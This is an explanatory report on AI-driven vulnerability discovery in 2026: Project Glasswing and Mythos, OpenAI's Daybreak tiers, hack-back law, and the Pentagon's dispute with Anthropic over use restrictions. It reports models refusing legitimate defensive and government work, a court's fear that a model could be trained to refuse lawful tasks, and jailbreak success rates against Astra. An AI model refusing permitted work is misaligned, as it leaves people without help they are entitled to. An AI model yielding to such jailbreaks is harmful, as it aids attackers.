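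The repair could break the Act in at least two ways. The Act prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining information from it. The developer would do this as soon as it entered a server and read which version of the software was running. The Act also prohibits intentionally causing damage without authorization by sending a program or command. It defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system, so deliberately switching off a service might count as damage even if the service was dangerous.

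The Act exempts lawfully authorized work by police and intelligence agencies, but has no general exception for well-meaning private companies. The server's owner may also be able to sue. Losses of $5,000 within a year can be enough, and these include the cost of finding out what happened, so an owner who hired a security firm to investigate the intrusion could reach that sum quickly.

In 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people who accessed a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith, and who took care to avoid harm. This policy is more lenient than the statute and would help the developer's lawyers, but a later administration could withdraw it, and it does not bind state prosecutors, foreign courts or owners who sue. A company that entered 5,000 servers would also struggle to show that it had avoided harm, because the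 fix might disrupt unusual software on some of them.

The law can obstruct good work, but it also protects the owners of computer systems. An intruder can claim to be repairing a system, and owners cannot easily tell a careful engineer from a thief who patches the flaw he used to get in. A company might also learn valuable secrets inside a rival's servers. If anyone with a good fix could enter any computer, owners would have to trust the judgement of every security firm and AI agent that tried to help.

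The problem disappears if users give permission, which they can do by agreeing to automatic updates when they install a program. The developer in the example could tell the 5,000 businesses about the flaw or send the fix to the server's maker to distribute. These routes are lawful but slower, and some owners will never respond.

### How the FBI entered private servers in 2021

In early 2021, hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange Server, which many organizations use to run their own email. They read messages and installed web shells, small programs that let an intruder send commands to a server over the internet. Microsoft published fixes on 2 March that closed the flaws but did not remove web shells already in place.

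Owners removed the web shells from thousands of computers, but hundreds remained, and the FBI obtained a court's permission to remove them. According to Hunton's *Court Authorizes FBI to Remove Web Shells from Compromised Microsoft Exchange Servers* (2021), the FBI sent a command through each shell that made the server delete only the shell. Investigators copied the shells first. The Justice Department announced the operation on 13 April, six weeks after Microsoft released its fixes.

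A 2016 change to the rules of federal criminal procedure allowed one court to authorize this across the country. In a hacking case, a judge can now issue a single warrant to search damaged computers remotely if they are spread over five or more judicial districts. Previously, investigators might have needed a warrant in each district.

The operation only removed the shells. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Effort to Disrupt Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Server* warned that owners might still have to update their software and expel hackers from their networks. A hacker who had installed a second program would still have access, and an unpatched server could be attacked the same way again. A warrant to patch the servers might have been harder to justify, because warrants let police search for and seize things, and deleting a criminal's tool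 is closer to that than installing new software.

The FBI also acted without the owners' knowledge, according to SecurityWeek. It had legal authority but had not sought their trust. Its action was easier to defend because the command was narrow and the servers already contained a criminal's program. Judges would face a harder case if the government used a model to find and repair previously unknown flaws, because many of the computers would show no sign of a break-in. The 2016 rule applies to computers that someone has already damaged, so it may not cover a server that is merely vulnerable. Congress would probably have to create a new power for the government to repair such servers without the owners' consent.

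### Proposals to license private operations

In 2026 the American government moved towards letting companies act outside their own networks. The Trump administration's national cybersecurity strategy, released on 6 March, proposed a larger role for companies in operations against foreign adversaries, ransomware groups and other cybercriminals. An analysis in Lawfare contrasts this with ordinary defence, in which a company monitors its own network and blocks malicious traffic. "Hacking back" usually means acting on someone else's network.

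On 15 July, Senator Mike Lee and Congressman Tim Burchett introduced versions of the *Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act* (2026), which would let the president issue a modern form of letters of marque to private American organizations. These letters once allowed private ships to attack a country's enemies. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to grant them, but the government has hardly used them since the War of 1812. Lee's office says in *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (2026) that "digital privateers" could raid cartels, cybercriminals and foreign adversaries.

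Another Lawfare article criticizes an earlier letters-of-marque bill, from 2025, for not specifying whether a privateer that recovered stolen money would have to return it to the victims. The narrower Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act of 2019 would have let hacked companies disrupt an attack on their own network and monitor the attacker, but would not have created a general business of raiding criminals.

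On 12 August, before Congress had passed either version of the July bill, Trump signed a memorandum on international cybercrime. Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) describes a programme whose participants launch counterattacks against hackers on behalf of victims. A president cannot repeal a criminal statute by memorandum, so participants' legal protection presumably depends on acting under a government agency's authority, within the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's exemption. Companies outside the programme would gain no new right to hack anyone.

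Supporters of letting companies strike back at attackers can reasonably argue that companies often see attacks first and have more skilled staff than the police. But attackers commonly work through hijacked computers, so a company that struck back at the apparent source could disable a clinic whose server the criminals were using. It might also break the law of the country where the server is located, since an American licence has no force there. One reader of Schneier on Security's *Is “Hackback” Official US Cybersecurity Strategy?* (2026) objected that companies would exercise state power without the constitutional safeguards that restrain a government.

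These proposals would help an AI defender less than their wording suggests, because they permit action against attackers but not repairs to potential victims' systems. A developer that knew of a thousand vulnerable hospitals might be allowed to disrupt a ransomware gang, which could delay an attack and lengthen the head start, but it would still need each hospital's consent to fix its servers.

Owners could give that consent in advance. A hospital could sign an agreement that let named engineers from its software supplier install urgent fixes at certain hours, as long as they had a tested way to undo them and the supplier paid for any damage. The agreement would settle who had authority to install fixes, and resolve much of the question of trust, before the head start began. It would also make installation faster. It would not help businesses that never signed one, including those that had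 forgotten they still had an old server running.

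## Defensive use by companies in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a group of software makers a model that Anthropic refused to sell to the public, so that they could fix their products before attackers had a similar model. Most of the software makers could fix their own code and send updates straight to customers. The project soon found flaws much faster than people could fix them. The gap was widest in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain.

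### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos

Anthropic's launch announcement of 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes Claude Mythos Preview as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within a few weeks, the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. Another flaw was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, Mythos combined several flaws to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

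Mythos also wrote many working attacks without human guidance, which made it dangerous to sell. Anthropic had no safeguards that could reliably block an attacker's requests, and planned to test new ones on a less capable model first. It also expected other developers to build similar models soon, and some of them might be less careful. Keeping Mythos private would therefore only delay attackers' access to such a model, so Anthropic set up Glasswing to fix software flaws in the meantime.

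### Who got access, and on what terms

Anthropic's 11 launch partners were the technology companies Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could search their own code and open-source code for flaws, test finished programs without seeing the source code, and stage attacks on their own systems.

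Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security organizations.

On 2 June, after several weeks of work with its partners, open-source maintainers and the US government, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. The group included organizations in power, water, health care, communications and hardware, few of which had been in the first round. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing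 into Critical Infrastructure* notes that Anthropic did not name the organizations or their countries.

A week later, Glasswing members began to move to a successor, Mythos 5. Anthropic released the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5, with safeguards that block dual-use security work. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), business customers could also use Mythos 5 indirectly from 21 August, through a tool named Claude Security. The customer submits its own code and gets back a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but cannot give Mythos any other instructions. That restriction makes it much harder to ask for an attack, but it does less to stop someone looking for flaws in open-source code, because they could copy the code and try to submit it as their own.

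In October, Anthropic replaced these arrangements with three levels of access, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) puts existing Glasswing members in the Specialized level, which has the strictest requirements. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every new applicant for that level. Independent researchers and volunteer maintainers can apply only for Defense access.

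### What the partners found in their own software

Anthropic published the first results on 22 May in a progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). In about a month, Anthropic and around 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and judged that Mythos raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

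Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos. It had found less than a tenth as many with an earlier Anthropic model in a version released shortly before. This is some of the best evidence for Glasswing, because Mozilla was fixing its own product and had little reason to spend its engineers' time on flaws that weren't real. But Mythos did not find every flaw. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber later found 81 more high-severity flaws in Firefox, although some of them may have been in newer code.

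Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. The institute is independent of Anthropic, so its result supports the decision to withhold the model. The simulations tested how well Mythos attacks, so they provide little evidence of how much it helps defenders.

The total of 10,000 is harder to judge. Anthropic did not publish a breakdown by partner or the details of most flaws, since that would have helped attackers. It also did not say how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed, although there were signs that they were fixing flaws faster. Palo Alto Networks, for example, included more than five times as many patches as usual in one release.

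### From finding to fixing

Anthropic itself used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. By 22 May, outside security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic's staff, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They judged 1,587 of these (90.6 percent) to be real and 1,094 (62.4 percent) to be high or critical. Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them (about 14 percent).

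These counts overlap, so they do not trace a single list of flaws from discovery to repair. About 175 of the 530 reported flaws went without any outside check to maintainers who had asked for raw findings, so only Mythos had rated those flaws as serious. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Nobody had yet checked most of the 6,202, so it would be misleading to say that maintainers had ignored all but 75.

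Anthropic gives three explanations for the low number of patches. Maintainers usually have 90 days to fix a flaw before it becomes public, and most of that time had not yet passed. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic probably missed some patches. Many maintainers also had too much to do. Some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they were already dealing with many poor AI-generated bug reports from other people.

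The totals that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 November help to test these explanations. They cover flaws of every severity, so the right comparison is with the total for May, which Coopersmith (2026) passed on to an open-source security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Flaws in open-source software | High or critical, 22 May | All severities, 22 May | All severities, 2 November |
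|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 6,202 | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 75 | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of those reported | 14% | 6% | 12% |

Maintainers seem to have fixed the worst flaws first. By May, they had patched only 22 of the 1,066 less serious flaws, or 2 percent. The share of all flaws patched doubled between May and November. But Anthropic reported new flaws much faster than maintainers fixed old ones, so the number without a known patch almost tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

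The 90-day window no longer explains much of this. By 2 November, maintainers had known about all 1,596 flaws in the May total for more than five months. Even if all 629 patches had been for those flaws, about 60 percent of the flaws would still have had no known fix. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because maintainers may have fixed some flaws quietly and others were duplicates. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company removed many duplicates from its totals in November.

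Reporting was slow too. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 reports of confirmed flaws. Duplicates explain part of the difference, and Anthropic says it also lacked the capacity to report every confirmed flaw.

Companies that repaired their own code did much better, even with a weaker model. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, customers used its publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to the fact that these companies could fix their own code without persuading a volunteer to act. Anthropic did not say how serious these vulnerabilities were, but the contrast suggests that another engineer would help open-source projects more than a better model would.

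### Checks by outsiders

The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in June that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" that he did not understand.

Anthropic's partial answer is a public ledger. For each flaw, the company publishes a hash, a string of characters calculated from a full description of the flaw. Nobody can work out the description from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company has not changed the text. The hash does not prove that a flaw is real, and outsiders still have to wait for the details. In June, VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software vulnerabilities, found ten flaws that Anthropic still had not revealed after the 90-day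 limit.

VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity examined the ledger again in late August and found that it listed 202 fixed flaws, while Anthropic claimed 421 in its summary (Garrity 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Anthropic had withdrawn 245 entries. Maintainers had fixed 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them, which may happen more often as unreported findings get older.

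He also found that, among flaws both Claude and the maintainers had rated for severity, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3 percent. This roughly agrees with the findings of Anthropic's outside firms, which confirmed the severity of 62.4 percent of the flaws that Mythos had rated high or critical. Any count that relies on Claude's ratings therefore needs a discount of perhaps 40 percent, which would still leave thousands of serious flaws.

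An individual project can get a higher share of false alarms than average. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, received five findings from Mythos. According to Garrity, one was a real vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms. Five findings are too few to disprove Anthropic's figure of 90.6 percent. But a volunteer who has to check five findings to fix one vulnerability may well be slower to open the next report.

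### Whether the repairs can beat attackers

A defence works in time if finding vulnerabilities, fixing them and installing the fixes takes less time than the head start. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute put the leading Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. If that lag applied to Mythos Preview, a comparable open-weight model would have arrived between early August and early November.

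Anthropic says that maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a high- or critical-severity flaw that Mythos finds. If Anthropic reports such a flaw on the day Mythos finds it, the patch would come about two weeks after discovery on average.

| Time to patch | Time left to install, with a four-month lag | Time left to install, with a seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 106 days | 196 days |
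| 90 days | 30 days | 120 days |

A browser that updates itself within a week is safe in all four cases. But owners of medical devices and industrial equipment often take months or years to install updates, as Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) notes. A hospital that updates its equipment every 180 days would be sure to finish in time only in the case with the 14-day patch and the seven-month lag.

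The two-week average probably understates how long a fix takes. It presumably includes only flaws that have already been patched, which leaves out the slowest cases. It also leaves out the time before a maintainer hears about the flaw. If Anthropic took 60 days to check and report a flaw and the maintainer took another 90 to patch it, a four-month head start would end about a month before the fix existed.

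Anthropic's policy is to wait about 45 days after a flaw is patched before releasing its details, because attackers can learn from a published fix. But in open-source software the patch itself is public, and a skilled attacker may not need the details.

The head start could have been longer or shorter than the institute's estimate suggests. In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. The institute's figure describes a general lag and does not show that any particular open-weight model had caught up with Mythos by November. But Anthropic also says that many publicly available models can already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones, so defenders may never have had a head start on the easier flaws.

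### OpenAI's restricted access

OpenAI began with a wider group of users. In April it gave vetted defenders a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber and promised $10 million in credits to teams with few resources, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*. In May it launched a broader programme, Daybreak, which CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* describes as more open than Anthropic's but still carefully controlled.

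Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that defenders complained the leading models refused to help with too much of their legitimate work. OpenAI responded on 10 August with two levels of access. Daybreak Blue gives approved users OpenAI's general model at the time, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the outer filters that screen security requests. Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that has extra training in hacking tasks and refuses far less often.

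OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) includes a test of how often each model completes requests for advanced attack techniques. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 percent. The general model completed 1.5 percent with its filters and 2 percent without them, so Blue users still get almost none of this help, though they may not need it for ordinary defence. On another OpenAI test, which asked models to find flaws and write them up, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than the general model, perhaps because its reports were shorter. The restricted model is mainly useful to specialists who must build an attack to prove that a flaw is dangerous.

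OpenAI checks users' identities, monitors their work, limits what they may use the models for and makes them sign legal statements. Since September, individual users have also needed a physical security key to log in. Individuals can apply for both Daybreak levels, but Anthropic's two higher levels are open only to organizations.

OpenAI became more cautious with its next model, Astra. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the level at which its safety policy requires stronger safeguards during development and before release. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra had reached it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a Critical model as one that, given suitable tools and access, can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and develop attacks on them without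 human direction.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra that month but gave its most advanced security functions only to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* reports that OpenAI planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue. In tests where people tried to trick the model, Astra refused 91.5 percent of prohibited requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in 12 still succeeded, which helps explain why OpenAI did not rely on refusals alone.

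The two companies had started from different positions, but by September each sold a public model that blocked dangerous security work and kept a less restricted version for customers it had vetted.

OpenAI's main open-source project, Patch the Planet, puts more effort into repairs than Anthropic's scanning did. OpenAI runs it with the security firm Trail of Bits, whose experts check findings and help write and test patches before maintainers see them. ITPro reported in June that more than 30 projects had agreed to take part, including curl and the programming language Python. The total has since reached 65, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak*. The teams have identified 1,885 issues and written 661 patches, and maintainers have accepted 458 of them.

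OpenAI's teams had about seven patches accepted per project, compared with fewer than one per project in Anthropic's November figures. The comparison is biased in OpenAI's favour, because its projects volunteered and Anthropic reported flaws to ten times as many projects. OpenAI's accepted patches may also fix less serious problems than the typical flaw on Anthropic's list. Still, maintainers accepted 69 percent of the patches OpenAI's teams wrote, which suggests that a tested fix is much more useful to a busy volunteer maintainer than a report of a flaw.

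Anthropic also said in June that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes installed. In August it set aside $35 million in credits for organizations that patch open-source software or automate patching. However, many open-source projects are mainly short of people's time, which credits for using a model don't pay for.

### The nearest equivalent in biology

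Anthropic's Fable models block professional questions about biology and drug development, so Anthropic worked with the US government on the verification programme for life scientists who need Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the latest version scored 85.1 percent on a test of designing new proteins that attach to a chosen target, a common step in making drugs. The previous version scored 79.1 percent.

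The biology programme copies Glasswing's method of access but serves research and development in general rather than defence. Anthropic chose Glasswing's partners because attacks on their software could harm millions of people. A closer equivalent would begin with vaccine makers, public health laboratories and teams that watch for outbreaks. It could then measure how many days the model saved between the first samples of a new pathogen and a working test or vaccine.

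### Who chooses and who waits

Axios reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos. Anthropic and OpenAI decide which banks and hospitals get the best protection first, although neither company is accountable to those institutions' customers or patients. OpenAI regards sales of defensive security as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026), so it has a reason to favour organizations that will become large customers.

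Anthropic chooses partners by how many people an attack could affect, which is easier to defend than choosing by ability to pay. This also helps some people who never get access. Mythos found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use, which would have let an attacker perfectly imitate a bank's website. The repair protects users in poor countries as much as anyone else, provided their devices receive the update. But repairs to American software would not protect a tax system that a small country wrote for itself, and an attack on that system might never affect 100 million people.

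Anthropic has good reasons not to give everyone access to Mythos Preview at once. If each organization had a 0.5 percent chance per year of letting an outsider use its account, the chance that at least one did so in a given year would be about 22 percent with 50 organizations and 63 percent with 200. Someone has reportedly already gained unauthorized access to the model. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals will eventually need the most advanced tools, and at that scale outsiders would almost certainly get into some accounts. Wide access would therefore require safeguards that still work when an attacker gets in.

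Small organizations also face practical obstacles, though price is becoming less of one. A scan that sends the model 100 million tokens and gets back 10 million would have cost $3,750 at the original rate for Mythos Preview, and costs $1,200 with Mythos 5.2. Security requirements may be harder to meet. Even at the Defense level, users have until 15 December 2026 to adopt a phishing-resistant login method and replace the simple access keys that many programs rely on. A rural water company without a security specialist would probably need to hire someone to make these changes.

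Such a company would find it easier to buy a finished product from a security firm. Under Anthropic's October rules, a firm can apply to run the model over a customer's systems and hand over the results, but it cannot yet apply to sell a scanner built on this access that customers run themselves. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidized access over six months for local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks, charities and open-source maintainers. This is ten times what Anthropic offered at Glasswing's launch. Both offers consist of the company's own service, which costs less to provide than its list price.

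Organizations in some countries may not get access however well they protect their accounts. Anthropic considers the laws where an applicant operates and whether someone could force the applicant to hand over its access. A hospital could therefore be refused access because of its government, even though its patients are as vulnerable as anyone else's. Anthropic has not named the countries in its June expansion, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them are poor.

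At Glasswing's launch, Anthropic suggested that an independent body of companies and public institutions might eventually take over such work, and the Cloud Security Alliance supports the idea. That body could publish its admission criteria and hear appeals from organizations it turned down. Anthropic decides with the US government who gets the highest level of access, and foreign hospitals and banks have no say in those decisions.

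## Disputes between governments and developers over use in 2026

Between February and June 2026, the US government and Anthropic clashed three times over who could use the company's models and for what. The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on its own use, while the White House and the Commerce Department wanted tighter limits on use by everyone else.

### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and that summer the Pentagon offered agreements of the same size to OpenAI, Google and xAI. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its terms for the public and allowed offensive hacking. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a human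 decision.

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, its own AI platform, and told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put a similar clause in every contract for buying AI.

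Anthropic thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. American agencies have bought location records from data brokers without a warrant, but they have never had enough staff to study every citizen's movements. An AI model might do this without anyone breaking the law. If Congress banned it, "all lawful uses" would no longer include it, and Anthropic would have much less need for a rule of its own.

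Pentagon officials objected to a supplier having any say in military decisions. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, and that they would never hold a veto over his department. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic had told officials in December that they would have to call it in real time to get an exception. This was the Pentagon's best argument, because a commander under attack cannot wait for a company to grant one.

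Michael later described the limits more broadly. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), an article on a partisan website, quotes him as telling CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Lin's order records only the two narrower limits as in place when talks broke down.

Even those two limits gave Anthropic little practical control. They existed only in the contract. The company could not switch the model off or see what the military asked Claude, so it might never have found out if an agency had broken the rules.

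### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He praised Claude's abilities and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without the restrictions.

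Hegseth chose the label, which treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, over the other threat, which treated the company as essential. The other threat would have been difficult to carry out, because the rules for priority orders let a supplier refuse a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company that did business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this ban would have stopped Amazon, which sells cloud services to the Pentagon, from offering Claude to anyone.

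OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Hegseth's January order requires such contracts to permit any lawful use. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly also agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. He had an interest in belittling a competitor's deal, though, and a technical safeguard that made a model refuse a task would restrict a soldier more directly than Anthropic's contract terms did.

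The Pentagon could do without Anthropic because other frontier developers were willing to replace it. If a single private company had built all the best models, Hegseth would have had to accept its limits, go without the models or force the company to comply. Competition between developers therefore strengthened the government's position against each of them, and made it harder for any one company to keep a safety rule that its competitors would drop.

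Civilian agencies soon followed Trump's order. The Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs stopped using Claude or began to remove it. Leaders at the Department of Homeland Security, which helps protect civilian computer networks, ordered staff to block Anthropic's tools. The agency responsible for nuclear weapons told its teams to pause any work that used the company's models.

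The Pentagon kept negotiating. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of its new label, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. According to Freedom Bunker, which cites CNBC, the military also used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed.

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic under two statutes, and the company had to challenge each label in a separate court. Congress wrote the first statute to protect military systems from sabotage by adversaries. Challenges under the second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go directly to the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington.

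In California, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims on 27 August. She found that officials had punished the company for criticizing them, which violated the First Amendment, and had not given it a fair chance to respond. The government's entire written justification was a four-page memo, which Michael finished after officials had already taken two of the three actions she reviewed. The government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after the military installed it. It conceded that the technology itself was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are hard to inspect.

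Lin stressed that the Pentagon could still choose whichever supplier it liked. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, thought she had given too little weight to the military's needs. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that courts should review national security decisions, but argues that a supplier creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a much weaker reason for Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic.

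The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon, and in April it refused to suspend the label while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a limited financial loss for one company against the danger of courts managing the military's AI purchases during a war.

On 25 September the same court upheld the label by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions. They thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse tasks that the department considered necessary and within its contract. In their view, the statute did not require a bad motive, so they could uphold the label without disagreeing with Lin's conclusions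 about the other law.

*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that the court also relied on past refusals that Anthropic had since resolved. In one case in the California record, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic arranged a more suitable setup.

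The majority's concern about training has some basis, because tests can miss rare refusals. If a new model wrongly refuses one military request in 1,000, a test of 1,000 typical requests would miss the problem about 37 percent of the time, and a test of 5,000 less than 1 percent of the time. The Pentagon already tests each version before using it, so it could reduce this risk by testing more. Sabotage triggered by a rare signal would be much harder to find.

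But every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the same reasoning could apply to OpenAI or Google. Anthropic made a similar argument on 13 October, when it asked all the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear the case. It said the panel had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

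The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad importance, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the full court will probably hear the case, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in late November.

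For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, although the September ruling does not bar other agencies from using it. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business. A developer can therefore still refuse particular military uses of its model, but it may lose all its defence customers as a result.

### The objection to wider access to Mythos

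In April, while agencies were phasing out Claude, Anthropic planned to give Mythos Preview to about 70 more organizations, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The White House reportedly opposed the plan, partly on security grounds. Officials also reportedly feared that computing power was too scarce to add users without hampering the government's own use of the model.

According to news reports from around the same time, cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency and NASA had just begun to deploy Mythos, and the White House budget office was preparing to let other agencies do so. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which was telling judges that Anthropic's products threatened its supply chain. In May, Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" because it was so good at finding and fixing software flaws. Lin saw this continued interest as evidence that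 officials did not really fear sabotage.

The security concern was reasonable, because each additional organization gave outsiders another account to break into. But the White House had to weigh that risk against the number of people the 70 additional organizations could have protected.

The concern about computing power is harder to justify as a reason to refuse access. There may well have been a real shortage, since a chip scanning a hospital's software cannot serve the NSA at the same time. But a contract could have reserved part of Anthropic's capacity for the government and let the company offer the rest to others. The government was also an interested party. If the NSA wanted Mythos partly to search Chinese networks for weaknesses, as later reports suggest, hospitals and water companies might have had to wait so that an intelligence agency could prepare attacks.

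A White House objection has no legal force by itself, but Anthropic had reasons to take it seriously because it was discussing Mythos with senior officials while asking the courts to lift the Pentagon's label. Its next expansion, on 2 June, covered about 150 organizations, twice as many as the April plan. If the objection caused the delay, the new users lost one to two months of a head start that Britain's AI Security Institute later estimated at four to seven months.

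### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, it received an export control directive that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban applied both inside and outside the United States and included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone in response. Willison (2026), a software developer whose program tried Fable 5 every minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m.

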